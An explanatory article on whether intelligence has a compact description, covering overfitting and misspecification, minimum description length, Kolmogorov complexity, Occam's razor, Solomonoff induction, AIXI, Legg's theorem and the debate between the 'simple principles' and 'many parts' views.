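# Does intelligence have a compact description? Simple models, wrong models and generalisation

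## What simple, misspecified and generalise mean

A *compact description* is a statement or program much shorter than the behaviour it accounts for. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, fits on one line, but given masses and starting positions, people can use it to work out the paths of planets and comets and the timing of the tides. Whether intelligence has a compact description is an open question in artificial intelligence and cognitive science. Researchers have given three main answers: that it does, that intelligence is a collection of many unlike parts with no short summary, and that the recipe for producing an intelligent system is short but a description of the system itself is long. Much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from statistics, and an example with ten data points is enough to introduce most of it.

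### A line and a polynomial

Suppose the true relation between two quantities is y = x. Someone measures y at each whole number x from 0 to 9, using an instrument that reads 0.1 too high or too low at random. The readings are 0.1, 0.9, 1.9, 3.1, 4.1, 4.9, 6.1, 6.9, 7.9 and 9.1. The best-fitting straight line has a slope of 0.999 and misses each point by about 0.1. A ninth-degree polynomial, which has ten adjustable coefficients, passes through all ten points exactly.

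The two curves almost coincide in the middle of the range. At x = 4.5, the line gives 4.50 and the polynomial gives 4.47. The polynomial begins to swing near the edge, and at x = 8.5 the line gives 8.5 and the polynomial gives 9.3. At x = 10, one step past the last reading, the line gives 9.99 and the polynomial gives −48.3. At x = 11, the line gives 10.99 and the polynomial gives −515.

The polynomial's value at x = 10 is a weighted sum of the ten readings, with weights that alternate in sign and run up to 252. An instrument error of 0.1 in the reading with the largest weight therefore moves the prediction by about 25. Because the polynomial fits all ten known points perfectly, checking the fit there would not reveal this problem.

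### Three measures of simplicity

The easiest way to measure a model's simplicity is to count its *parameters*, the numbers one adjusts to fit it. The line has two and the polynomial has ten, so the line is simpler. Statisticians routinely choose between models using two scores, AIC and BIC, which each add to a model's misfit a penalty that grows with the number of parameters.

*Description length* is the number of bits needed to write down a model and the errors it leaves in the data. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald writes this total as L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the length of the data when encoded using the hypothesis. The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the hypothesis with the smallest total.

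Each of the ten readings, written to one decimal place, is one of a hundred possible values between 0.0 and 9.9. Recording one takes about 6.6 bits, so the raw list takes about 66. A slope and an intercept at the same precision take 13 bits, and recording whether each reading lies above or below the line takes ten more, for a total of about 23. The ninth-degree polynomial leaves no errors to record, but it saves no bits, because every possible list of ten readings has its own polynomial and picking out the right one takes as many bits as the list.

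The most general measure is *Kolmogorov complexity*, K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Grünwald illustrates it with strings of 10,000 binary digits. A one-line loop prints "0001" 2,500 times. For a record of fair coin tosses, the shortest program is almost certainly one that contains the whole record. The digits of π look random but have a short program. The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string. However, that constant can dominate when the string is short, and no program can find the shortest program for every string. K is therefore a theoretical definition, and people who want an actual number use description length in a more limited code.

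These measures can disagree badly. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, gives a smooth function with one parameter, α, that reproduces any dataset whatever to any chosen precision:

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α)

The trick is to write each data point in binary with τ digits and join the results into one long number. Each step in x shifts the number by τ digits, bringing the next data point to the front, and the sine and arcsine only make the shifting smooth. Boué encoded 95 daily values of the S&P 500 share index at 8 bits each, which required an α of about 760 bits, or 230 decimal digits. The curve follows the index for 95 days and then takes random values. With one parameter, this model counts as simpler than a straight line, which has two. But its description is as long as that of the data, and description length is a better guide than parameter count to how well it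 predicts.

Models with equal parameter counts can differ too. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, compared two economic theories of how people value gambles, each with two parameters. In expected utility theory as Cueva set it up, both parameters bend the same curve, the one that turns money into satisfaction. In the rival, dual theory, one parameter sets the curvature and the other the height of a curve that distorts probabilities, so the theory can match a much wider range of behaviour. MDL captures the difference in a complexity term:

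COMP = log Σ P(u | best fit to u)

The sum runs over every possible dataset u, so COMP is large when a model can fit almost any of them. COMP was 1.88 for expected utility and 5.12 for dual theory, so MDL ranks dual theory above expected utility only if dual theory makes the observed choices at least about 25 times as probable as expected utility does.

Cueva then simulated 10,000 noisy datasets of 50 gambles from each theory and checked how often each criterion identified the theory that had generated the data. When that was expected utility, AIC and BIC identified it 48% of the time, no better than chance, because dual theory so often fitted the noise better. MDL identified it 99% of the time. When dual theory had generated the data, every criterion did well. The simulations give a clear test because one of the two theories generated the data, which we can't assume about real people's choices.

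### Overfitting and misspecification

The ninth-degree polynomial is the standard illustration of *overfitting*, in which a model fits the noise in its data as if it were part of the pattern. Linear models can overfit too. *Can Linear Models Overfit?* (2020) fits a plane to data in which one of the two inputs is pure noise. The correct coefficient for that input is zero, but the fitted value is −0.0496, which makes the predictions slightly worse.

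More data fixes overfitting. With errors of 0.1 in the readings, the polynomial's prediction at x = 10 is typically off by about 43. If the experimenter takes 10,000 readings at each of the ten points and averages them, the typical error falls to 0.43. This works because the family of ninth-degree polynomials includes the true line, y = x, which has a slope of one and every other coefficient equal to zero.

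A *misspecified* model is a family in which no setting of the parameters reproduces the process that made the data, so more data cannot fix it. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* contrasts this with overfitting, using the example of a straight line fitted to a parabola, where more data only determines the wrong line more precisely. The fitted line also depends on which part of the parabola the data came from. Statistics textbooks make a related distinction when they divide a model's error into *bias* and *variance*. *Supervised Machine Learning* describes variance as "the error due to a lack of data", while bias includes the error from using too narrow a family of models.

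A complex model can be right and still predict worse than a simple, wrong one. With ten readings, the polynomial family contains the true relation but gives −48.3. If the true relation had been very slightly curved, the straight line would have been misspecified but still a much better choice for predicting at x = 10. Grünwald notes that the best fit within a small family is usually close to the best the family can do on new data from the same source, and that its error on the old data is a reliable estimate of its error on the new. Neither holds with a very rich family and few data points. His examples of wrong but useful models include spam filters and linear models in economics and psychology.

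### Generalisation and extrapolation

*Generalisation* is accuracy on cases that were not used to fit the model. New cases from the source that supplied the training data are *in distribution*, and cases from a different source are *out of distribution*. Grünwald's point is about cases "from the same source", so it concerns in-distribution cases, as do most of the reassuring theorems in statistics.

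*Extrapolation* is prediction for inputs outside the range of the training data, like x = 10 in the example. Grünwald describes a learner that approximates the exponential function eˣ by polynomials on the interval from −1 to 1. No polynomial equals eˣ, so every candidate is misspecified, but with more data the learner can use higher degrees and get arbitrarily close to eˣ on that interval. This guarantee doesn't hold outside the interval. The cubic 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 stays within 0.06 of eˣ between −1 and 1, but at x = 10 it gives 228, while the true value is about 22,026.

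A case can also be out of distribution when every measured variable is within its usual range. Steinhardt imagines a model of which drinks people buy, fitted to records that leave out the temperature. If the records come from a hot summer and a shop uses the model in January, the predictions go wrong even though the prices and products are familiar, because the temperature has changed. Steinhardt proposes that a good model should be accurate across many such situations, including ones that have not happened. He concedes that it is unclear how to train for this, since nobody has data from situations that did not occur.

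### Occam's razor

*Occam's razor* is the rule of preferring the simplest theory among those that explain the evidence equally well. The usual reason for it is that a learner without this preference overfits. *Preferring Simplicity* (Gilboa and Samuelson, 2009) starts with two commuters who record whether a bus runs in successive half-days and get 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Sally adopts the theory that the bus runs every second half-day. Lisa cares only about fit and adopts the theory that the record lists the binary digits of 43/128. Her theory matches all six observations and predicts 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 for the next six.

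They turn this into a game with three players. Fate picks the process that generates an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. Evolution picks the rule by which an agent ranks theories. Each round, the agent predicts the next digit using a theory at the top of its ranking, and Evolution is scored on the agent's long-run success rate. An agent that ranks by fit alone will always have some perfectly fitting theories that predict 0 next and others that predict 1, so it has no basis for choosing between them and may never do better than chance. An agent that also ranks by simplicity starts with the simplest theory, discards each one that fails, and reaches the true one after finitely many failures. The agents have unlimited memory and computing power, so simple theories don't have an advantage here because they are easier to use.

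This works only if the truth is at some finite position on the list and the sequence doesn't come from a "simplicity trap", a process designed to defeat anyone who prefers simple theories. A more cautious version of the preference protects against these traps. If the sequence is noisy, the agent must also wait until a theory has fit well for a long time before adopting it.

The game supports a slightly weaker claim than the razor. Working down a list succeeds with any fixed order in which every theory has only finitely many ahead of it, and Gilboa and Samuelson say that the order could come from plausibility, taste or social convention. Learning needs some ranking that does not come from the data. An *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit equally well, and a preference for short descriptions, which some researchers see in neural networks, is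 a *simplicity bias*. The bias can matter more than the size of the model. *Free Poly* (2025) argues that the textbook lesson about polynomials is wrong as a general rule, and that polynomials can still predict well when their degree is far higher than memorising the data requires. With more coefficients than data points, infinitely many polynomials fit perfectly, so how well the chosen one predicts depends on which of them the fitting procedure returns.

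Grünwald calls Occam's razor a strategy for small samples, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false. He considers it sensible even when the process behind the data is immensely complicated, so using it doesn't imply that the world is simple. A researcher studying intelligence can use the razor to choose which theory to try first, but not as evidence that a short theory is correct.

### Four things a compact description could describe

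People who ask whether intelligence has a compact description may mean any of four things, and the answer could be yes for one and no for the others.

One is an *ideal standard of reasoning*, a statement of what perfect inference or perfect choice would be. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed that the ultimate model of a body of data is the shortest program that prints it. That proposal fits in one sentence, but no computer can carry it out in general. A standard can therefore be very short without explaining how anything is intelligent.

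Another is a *learning procedure*, which turns experience into competence. The *finished mind* it produces, including everything learned, is a separate thing to describe. *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, gives a rough sense of how much longer the second description might be for humans. The genetic difference between human and chimpanzee brains is perhaps 125 million bits, on the guess that half the genetic difference between the species concerns the brain. A coarse description of the connections in one adult brain would take about 70 quadrillion bits, over 500 million times as many. The first figure understates the information in the learning procedure because it leaves out the genes that humans share with chimpanzees, but even the whole genome of 3 billion base pairs holds only about 6 billion bits.

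Kolmogorov complexity complicates the contrast slightly. If a fixed procedure turns a body of experience into a mind with no other outside input, then K(mind) is at most K(procedure) + K(experience) plus a small constant. A finished mind can therefore have a shorter description than a list of its connections, but that description may have to include much of the mind's experience.

The last is *regularities in behaviour*, meaning formulas that predict what people do without any claim about the underlying mechanism. Examples are expected utility theory, with its two parameters, and the two-parameter laws psychologists use to relate a light's intensity to how bright it looks. Such a formula could predict well for a great many people and still contain no information about how to build a mind.

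## The view that intelligence has a short description

Researchers who hold this view claim that a few general principles govern how an intelligent system learns, infers and chooses. They don't claim that everything a person knows would fit on a page. Some argue from the history of science, or from the range of things a single brain can do. Others point to formulas of a line or two that define perfect prediction and perfect choice.

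### The lesson of astronomy and chemistry

Michael Nielsen, who wrote *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, gives three examples of varied phenomena that turned out to have simple explanations. The first is the motion of objects in the sky. People in the 16th century saw stars move at a regular pace and comets appear without warning, and anyone who expected a few principles to cover all these objects would have looked foolish. Newton's theory of gravitation later covered them all, as well as the flight of projectiles on Earth. "The 16th century's foolish optimist seems in retrospect like a pessimist," Nielsen writes. The second example is chemistry, where Mendeleev's periodic table put a huge variety of substances in order and a few rules of quantum mechanics later explained the table. The third is natural selection, which explains the diversity of living things.

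Nielsen concludes from these cases only that brains seeming to do something very complicated is a poor reason to rule out a simple explanation. That seems right, but the examples are all successes, so they don't show how often a complicated subject turns out to have a simple explanation. Nobody has found, or expects to find, a short law for the irregular verbs of English. Natural selection also supports his argument less than gravity does, because someone who knew only its short principle could not work out how a kidney functions.

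Nielsen also cites a ferret experiment that Mriganka Sur's team reported in *Nature* in 2000. The team rerouted signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex, which normally processes sound. The auditory cortex then developed orientation columns, small slabs of neurons that each respond to visual stimuli from a particular direction. These columns formed a map like the one in the visual cortex, though less orderly. The ferrets could also learn to respond differently to lights flashing from different directions. If the auditory cortex can organise itself to process sight, it probably shares some principles of learning with the visual cortex. Nielsen calls this limited evidence, because the tests measured only crude vision. The experiment also doesn't show how long a description of the shared principles would be.

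Nielsen's main reason for favouring a simple algorithm is practical. He thinks researchers who believe in one will try bolder things and discover more, even if they turn out to be wrong. This is a reason to search for a short description, but it isn't evidence that one exists. Nielsen doubts that anyone will find a really short program for intelligence.

### Fire, handaxes and nuclear reactors

In 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, a page of the book's online supplement, asks how someone living thousands of years ago could have guessed that people would one day understand fire. One clue was that fire burned in many places and in much the same way each time. Something that keeps happening probably has a common cause,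 unlike last week's winning lottery numbers, which came up once and have no deeper explanation.

Intelligence also recurs in every human, and evolution produced it by blind search. More importantly for the argument, the human brain handles very different tasks. Bees' brains are specialised for hives, and bees cannot build dams, whereas the genes that let people chip handaxes are more or less the genes that later produced the inventors of agriculture, guns and nuclear reactors. Evolution never selected anyone for reactor design, so the ability must have come from something more general. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that if humans had needed a separate brain area for each skill, that would have been evidence against deep principles.

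This argument is stronger than the one from Newton because it concerns intelligence itself and its proponents name an observation that would have counted against it. However, it is better evidence that intelligence is general than that it has a short description. A general mechanism could have a long description, and reactor designers also relied on centuries of physics and engineering that no genome contains.

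The supplement to If Anyone Builds It mostly defends the claim that people can understand intelligence, which is weaker than the claim that intelligence has a short description. For example, it says people already understand all the principles behind Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, because programmers wrote it by hand. It also argues that human minds must have structure that science hasn't yet described, since your mother can predict your behaviour better than the best formal models of brains can. For large language models, it concedes that a description that is both complete and short may not exist, because the machinery behind one behaviour could be spread over a thousand places in the network. It compares this to fire, which chemists understand even though nobody may ever predict which fragment of a burning log will become the first ember to float away.

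### Candidate principles, and a guess at the code

Tomaso Poggio, who studies the theory of learning at MIT, has gone further and proposed what the principles might be. In *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, Poggio and Gabrieli (2026) claim that intelligence "must rest on fundamental principles, just as physics rests on conservation laws and thermodynamics". They compare today's AI to the study of electricity between Volta in 1800 and Maxwell in 1864, when people could build useful devices but had no theory of them. They think the same principles, or closely related ones, probably explain both the kind of intelligence that evolution produced and the kind that engineers produced.

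Poggio and Gabrieli's first candidate is *sparse compositionality*, the idea that the functions worth learning are built from small parts, each with only a few inputs. For a function of eight inputs, each with ten possible values, a full table of outputs has 100 million entries. If the function is a tree of seven steps, each combining two ten-valued quantities into a third, seven tables of 100 entries describe it completely. A learner that assumes this structure has to find 700 numbers instead of 100 million. They say the structure follows from efficient computability, because any function a computer can evaluate efficiently breaks down into small steps of this kind.

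The structure doesn't guarantee that a learner can find the parts. For example, the rule "answer 1 if an odd number of these eight bits are 1" is a tree of seven two-input steps, but if the bits are random, any seven bits reveal nothing about the answer without the eighth. Neural networks learn by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters a little in whichever direction reduces the error. On a rule like this, it has almost no information about which direction to take. The second candidate, *genericity*, is the assumption that in the functions we care about, unlike this one, each input has some effect of its own, so a learner can make progress through small improvements. Poggio and Gabrieli admit that this principle is more conjectural. If both principles hold, they explain why a simple learning procedure can work in our world, but they don't describe the mind it produces.

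In an early 2023 interview, Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack’s ‘Different Path’ to Artificial General Intelligence*, the programmer John Carmack predicted that the source code for a machine with general human abilities would be "a few tens of thousands of lines of code". One person could write that much, whereas the Chrome browser has 20 to 30 million lines. His reasons were that the core code of systems such as GPT-3 and AlphaFold ran to only thousands of lines, on top of large supporting frameworks, and that human DNA holds less than a gigabyte, of which he assigned about 40 megabytes to the brain.

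Carmack's second reason does not by itself support his figure. At 40 characters a line, 30,000 lines come to 1.2 megabytes, about a thirtieth of the 40 megabytes he estimates for the brain. He says the genome is "not tightly coded", so his forecast depends on most of those 40 megabytes being redundant. His figure also excludes everything the program learns.

### Solomonoff's predictor

The best-known formal candidates are definitions of an ideal, not predictions about code. Yudkowsky and Soares count one of them, the Solomonoff prior, as progress that science has already made in understanding intelligence. It specifies how much more to trust a simple hypothesis than a complicated one, which Occam's razor leaves open.

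Solomonoff's predictor uses every program that fits the record so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones. Fix a universal computer U, meaning one that can run any program, and write programs as strings of bits. The weight of a record x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

where the sum runs over every program p whose output on U begins with x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. (Bits that U never reads don't count as part of p.) The term 2^(−|p|) is the probability of producing p by tossing a coin for each bit, so M(x) is the probability that a random program's output starts with x. Each additional bit halves a program's weight. The predicted probability that the next digit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the record with a 1 added at the end.

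Gilboa and Samuelson describe two commuters, Sally and Lisa, whose theories both fit the bus record 010101. Sally's theory predicts that a 0 comes next, and Lisa's predicts a 1. If Sally's program takes 10 bits and Lisa's takes 17, Sally's has 2⁷ = 128 times the weight. If no other programs fitted the record, the predictor would give a 0 a probability of 128/129, or 99.2%. If a 1 came instead, Sally's program would drop out of the sum and only Lisa's would remain.

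This rule limits the number of wrong guesses. Suppose a program of k bits generates the true sequence. That program always fits, so the total weight never falls below 2^(−k). The total starts at no more than 1, and whenever the predictor favours the wrong digit, programs with at least half of the remaining weight drop out. This can happen at most k times, because k halvings bring 1 down to 2^(−k). Solomonoff's predictor therefore makes at most 1,000 wrong guesses on an infinite sequence that has a 1,000-bit program, even with no advance information about the sequence.

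### AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure

A predictor only watches. In 2000, Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff's rule with a rule for choosing actions and called the resulting agent AIXI. The agent and its environment take turns. In each cycle the agent takes an action a, and the environment returns an observation o and a reward r, which is a number. In cycle k, AIXI takes the action

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−|q|)

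The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- q is a program that could be the environment. The last sum covers every q that, given the actions a₁ to aₘ, would return exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. Each counts with weight 2^(−|q|), as in Solomonoff's formula.
- The square bracket is the total reward from the present cycle, k, to the final one, m.
- Each Σ(or) adds up the results over everything the environment might return in that cycle.
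- Each max assumes that the agent will take its best action when that later cycle comes. The "arg max" at the front picks the present action with the highest overall value.

Suppose AIXI has one cycle left, it can press a left or a right button, and two programs fit its history. Under the first program, which is 10 bits long, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. Under the second, which is 12 bits long, the left gives 0 and the right gives 3. The first program is two bits shorter, so it has four times the weight. The left button scores 4 × 1 = 4 and the right scores 1 × 3 = 3, so AIXI presses left. If the right button gave 5 under the second program, AIXI would press right, even though that button gives no reward under the simpler program.

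Hutter and his student Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, used the same weighting to define how intelligent any agent is:

Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and μ runs over every computable environment in which the total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in it. Υ (upsilon) is a weighted average of the agent's expected reward across all these environments, in which a 10-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. An agent that plays only chess scores badly because it fails in nearly every other environment. AIXI scores highest by construction if both formulas add up rewards in the same way.

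These definitions depend on the choice of universal computer, U. Some universal computers have a one-bit program for a peculiar game, which gives that game half the maximum total weight of all programs. For Solomonoff's predictor, changing the computer adds only a constant to the limit on errors. An agent can suffer more lasting harm, because an early action based on a strange prior may permanently remove some of its options.

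### Why nobody can run them

Computing M(x) requires knowing which programs print x. Some programs run for a long time before printing anything and others run forever without printing, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually finish. A computer can approach M(x) from below by running all programs for longer and longer and adding the weight of each one that prints x. But it can't determine how much weight is still missing, so the accuracy of its prediction is unknown. AIXI needs the same sum for every possible future. The Legg–Hutter measure needs K(μ), which is also uncomputable, for infinitely many environments.

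Hutter also defined a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle, so each decision takes roughly t × 2^l steps. If l is 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text, 2^l is about 10³⁰¹. More practical methods give up much of the generality. The minimum description length principle, for example, is a computable approximation to Solomonoff's predictor, but it is only as good as the code people use to compress the data, and it needs considerably more data than Solomonoff's predictor does.

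The AI researcher Richard Ngo doesn't count AIXI as a simple and powerful theory of intelligence. He calls it a brute-force approach, and says he excludes it for the same reason he wouldn't call physics a simple and powerful description of biology. The laws of physics determine what every cell does, but biologists still need other concepts to explain cells. Similarly, AIXI's formula determines the best action in every situation, but does almost nothing to explain how a brain with limited time and energy finds a good one.

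Defenders of formal theory reasonably reply that a theory can begin by ignoring limits on computation. In the 1940s, Claude Shannon developed a mathematical theory of secrecy that assumed eavesdroppers had unlimited computing power. Cryptographers later built a theory around what eavesdroppers can feasibly compute, and modern encryption depends on it. AIXI may be a similar early step, but nobody has yet found the next one, a theory of intelligence that accounts for limited computation. Ngo's objection therefore seems right about AIXI as it stands, because AIXI is a compact ideal standard that explains very little about mechanism.

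### Legg's theorem

Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no predictor a computer can run is both as short and as general as Solomonoff's. The result holds even if the predictor has unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor *learns* a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however long that takes. Specifically, he showed that a predictor able to learn every sequence of Kolmogorov complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n.

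The proof begins with a way of defeating any given predictor. Ask the predictor for its first guess and write down the opposite digit. Show it that digit, ask for its next guess, write down the opposite again, and carry on forever. The predictor gets every digit of this sequence wrong. Here is what happens to three simple predictors, each of which guesses 0 until it has enough digits to apply its rule:

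| Rule for guessing the next digit | Some sequences it learns | Sequence that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last digit | 0000…, 1111… | 10101010… |
| Repeat the digit two places back | The above and 1010… | 11001100… |
| Repeat the digit four places back | The above and 11001100… | 11110000… |

In the first row, the predictor first guesses 0, so the sequence starts with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next digit is 0, and the sequence keeps alternating. Each later rule in the table learns the sequence that the previous rule failed to predict, but fails on a slightly longer pattern.

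The defeating sequence can be only slightly more complex than the predictor, because a program that prints it needs only a copy of the predictor and a short loop that runs the predictor and flips its answers. If the loop takes c bits, the sequence has a complexity of at most K(predictor) + c. Suppose that a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It doesn't learn its own defeating sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity above n. K(predictor) must therefore be greater than n − c. If the loop took 100 bits, for example, a predictor that learned every sequence of complexity up to 10,000 would need more than 9,900 bits.

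Making the guesses probabilistic doesn't help, because the loop can output whichever digit the predictor assigns the lower probability, and the predictor then does no better than chance. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this problem because no computer can run it. The loop therefore can't compute the guesses it would need to flip, so the sequence that would defeat the predictor isn't computable, and Solomonoff's guarantee covers only computable sequences.

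Legg also showed that the limit is nearly exact, by describing a predictor only slightly longer than n bits that can predict every sequence generated by a program of up to n bits. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side. Some of them print digits forever, while others stop or get stuck. The predictor has h, the number of programs that print forever, built in. It waits until h programs have printed enough digits, ignores the rest, and copies the next digit from one whose output matches the sequence so far. For n = 10,000, this predictor takes about 10,028 bits plus a constant, and nearly all of them are used to specify h, which lets the predictor work out which programs print forever. Legg proved that some individual sequences also require a long predictor, and he describes the extra information needed to predict them as something that no one can learn by watching the sequence.

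A further theorem shows that, once n is large enough, a given formal system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found this one, and print the predictor. The program would need only a description of the formal system and the number n, so it would describe the predictor in far fewer than n bits, which the first theorem rules out. Legg estimates that this limit appears at an n of around 1,000. He concludes that at some point people will have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment. Since an agent that seeks rewards has to predict them, he applies both results to agents as well.

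### How much the theorem rules out

Legg's theorem is about predictors that learn *every* sequence up to some complexity, so a single failure disqualifies a predictor. The proof uses the predictor's own code to construct a sequence that defeats it. A human opponent with a copy of the program might do the same, but most of what an intelligent system has to predict, such as the weather or the motion of planets, isn't designed to defeat it. A short predictor could therefore fail Legg's test and still succeed on nearly everything it encountered.

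Short predictors can also learn sequences far more complex than themselves. A random string of a million bits, repeated forever, has a complexity of about a million bits, but a simple program that looks for repeating blocks will learn it, because the data contain the string. In Legg's own, even simpler example, a predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that ends in endless zeros, however complicated its beginning.

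Legg also showed that the sequences that defeat simple predictors take an extraordinary number of steps to compute. He describes a predictor of fixed length that learns every sequence for which some program can reach the nth digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. Any program that computes a sequence this predictor can't learn must exceed that limit repeatedly, so at some point after the hundredth digit it needs more than 10³⁰ steps. If computers can simulate the processes around us in a reasonable number of steps, a single short predictor could in principle learn all of them.

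That predictor is useless in practice, however. To guess the digit after the fiftieth, it runs about 2⁵¹ programs for up to 2⁵¹ steps each, which would take a machine performing a billion billion steps a second about 160,000 years. Faster predictors have the original problem. Flipping a digit takes almost no computation, so the sequence that defeats a fast predictor is also quick to generate, and Legg notes that his theorem carries over to measures of complexity that include computing time. Any predictor that people could use will therefore fail on some sequences that are quick to generate. Whether those sequences matter depends on what our world is like. The theorem gives no information about that, which Poggio and Gabrieli try to supply with their two principles.

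Length in the theorem also differs from Carmack's count of code. A predictor in Legg's definition is one fixed program, so its length includes everything stored in it, even what it has kept from earlier training. Only the digits it receives from the sequence it is currently predicting don't count, because they are input. A 10,000-line learning program that has stored what it learned from a library is therefore a very long predictor. The theorem doesn't rule out a short learning procedure producing a long and general predictor, as long as the data it learns from contains the information that the harder sequences require.

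## The view that intelligence is many parts

Some researchers doubt that even the learning procedure behind human intelligence has a short description. They think people are clever because evolution gave them many different mechanisms, and that "intelligence" is a loose word for what those mechanisms do together.

### Minsky's society of agents

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, developed a version of this view in the 1970s and 1980s and called it the Society of Mind. In his theory, a mind is made of many simple processes, or "agents", that work in very different ways. Neural Networks and Deep Learning quotes his summary: "The trick is that there is no trick." He thought the power of intelligence came from the diversity of the agents rather than from a single principle.

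His evidence was largely anatomical. The brain has hundreds of regions with different structures, and many of them contribute to different mental activities. Evolutionary psychologists have also listed complex behaviours that appear in every culture, such as music, dance, swearing, the use of pronouns and a taboo on incest between mother and son. Many behaviours depend on particular small areas of the brain, which seem to be similar in everyone. If evolution wired in each of these abilities separately, scientists may need a separate explanation for each.

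Nielsen finds this interesting but unconvincing. He replies that different regions may still follow common principles, just as comets and planets move very differently under the same force. The rewired ferrets give his reply some support, since their auditory cortex learned to process sight. But the auditory and visual areas are both sheets of cortex and were fairly alike already, so the experiment doesn't show how much either has in common with a differently built structure such as the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories.

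The genome is large enough for Minsky's theory to be true, although Carmack used its size as evidence for a short program. Nielsen's guess for the genetic difference between human and chimpanzee brains, 125 million bits, is equivalent to about 25 million words of English. If 300 brain regions shared those words equally, each would get about 83,000, roughly the length of a novel.

### Momentum or fitness

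In September 2018, Richard Ngo named the opposite view "realism about rationality". He defined it as "a mindset in which reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like fitness", as quoted in *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the debate that followed.

A billiard ball's momentum is its mass times its velocity, whatever the ball is made of. An organism's evolutionary fitness is roughly the number of descendants it can expect to leave, but no biologist can write an equation for that in terms of more basic traits. A white coat raises a hare's fitness in snow and lowers it on bare ground, by an amount that depends on the local predators, the hare's speed and much else. To state the hare's fitness, a biologist would need to describe its whole body, its genes and its surroundings. Ngo thinks there are excellent reasons to believe that no simple equation for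 fitness exists.

He suspects that intelligence is like this because every example we have is messy, including animal brains, human concepts and artificial neural networks. He accepts that the range of things people can do, which Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate with nuclear reactors, is some evidence for the other side. But a comparison with fitness weakens the argument from reactors considerably. A species can also thrive somewhere it never evolved to live, as rabbits did in Australia, and nobody concludes from this that fitness has a short formula.

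Vanessa Kosoy, who does mathematical research on AI safety, objected that fitness already has a good definition, the expected number of descendants, and that biologists routinely study evolution with mathematical models. Ngo answered that one can define intelligence just as easily, as average performance on a broad set of tasks. The Legg–Hutter measure is a definition of this kind. Such a definition gives a way to score intelligence, but Ngo was asking for a model of how it works.

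An equation that the biologist George Price published in 1970 shows why both of them have a point. In its simplest form, for organisms that pass on a trait unchanged, it is

change in average trait = Cov(fitness, trait) / average fitness

where Cov, the covariance, measures how far fitness and the trait rise together. Suppose half the bacteria in a dish resist an antibiotic. Score resistance as 1 and its absence as 0, so that the average is 0.5. With the drug in the dish, each resistant bacterium leaves three descendants and each of the others leaves one. The covariance is 0.5 and the average fitness is 2, so the average trait rises by 0.25, to 0.75. This is correct, because three of every four descendants are resistant. Without the drug, resistance might be a burden, so that resistant bacteria leave two descendants and the others three. The same equation then gives a fall of 0.1. The theory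 is short and exact, but someone has to supply the fitness values, and those depend on everything about the bacteria and the dish.

Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, thought rationality was probably more like fitness than momentum, but he didn't think this mattered much. Biologists treat fitness as a central idea even though they can't calculate it from an animal's traits. They have built other theories on it, such as kin selection, which explains why animals make sacrifices for their relatives. Demski would like a theory that does for minds what the theory of evolution did for species, and he doesn't need it to be as precise as physics.

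Ngo then restated his objection, arguing that a concept can be useful in ordinary cases but stop making sense at the extreme. Fitness is a good concept, for example, but a perfectly fit organism would presumably live forever and have infinitely many offspring. Biologists would learn little about evolution by studying it. If perfect rationality has the same problem, researchers who start from an ideal such as AIXI are starting in the wrong place.

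### Kosoy's argument from Occam's razor

Kosoy also argued that a simple theory of intelligence ought to exist. Nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, because Africa is one arbitrary continent among all those in the universe, and a description of it has to include the information that singles it out. A general theory of how planets form continents can be much shorter, and the theory of fundamental physics shorter still, because there is less to single out. Kosoy considers intelligence even more fundamental than physics, since people find the right physics by following rules for forming correct beliefs. She therefore expects a simple theory of minds in general, even though any particular mind is full of accidental detail.

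If she is right, this also answers Minsky better than Nielsen does, because the hundreds of brain regions would be facts about one continent.

In his exchange with Kosoy, Ngo (username ricraz) found this argument somewhat compelling but wasn't persuaded. He argued that people's use of intelligence to understand physics doesn't imply that intelligence is simple, since they also use mathematics to analyse tic-tac-toe, and mathematics is much more complicated than tic-tac-toe. He added that most human reasoning consists of drawing links between vague concepts, which nobody is close to formalising. Another participant objected more directly that rationality may well be fundamental in some sense without having a simple core.

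That objection seems right, because Occam's razor only helps researchers choose which theory of intelligence to try first.

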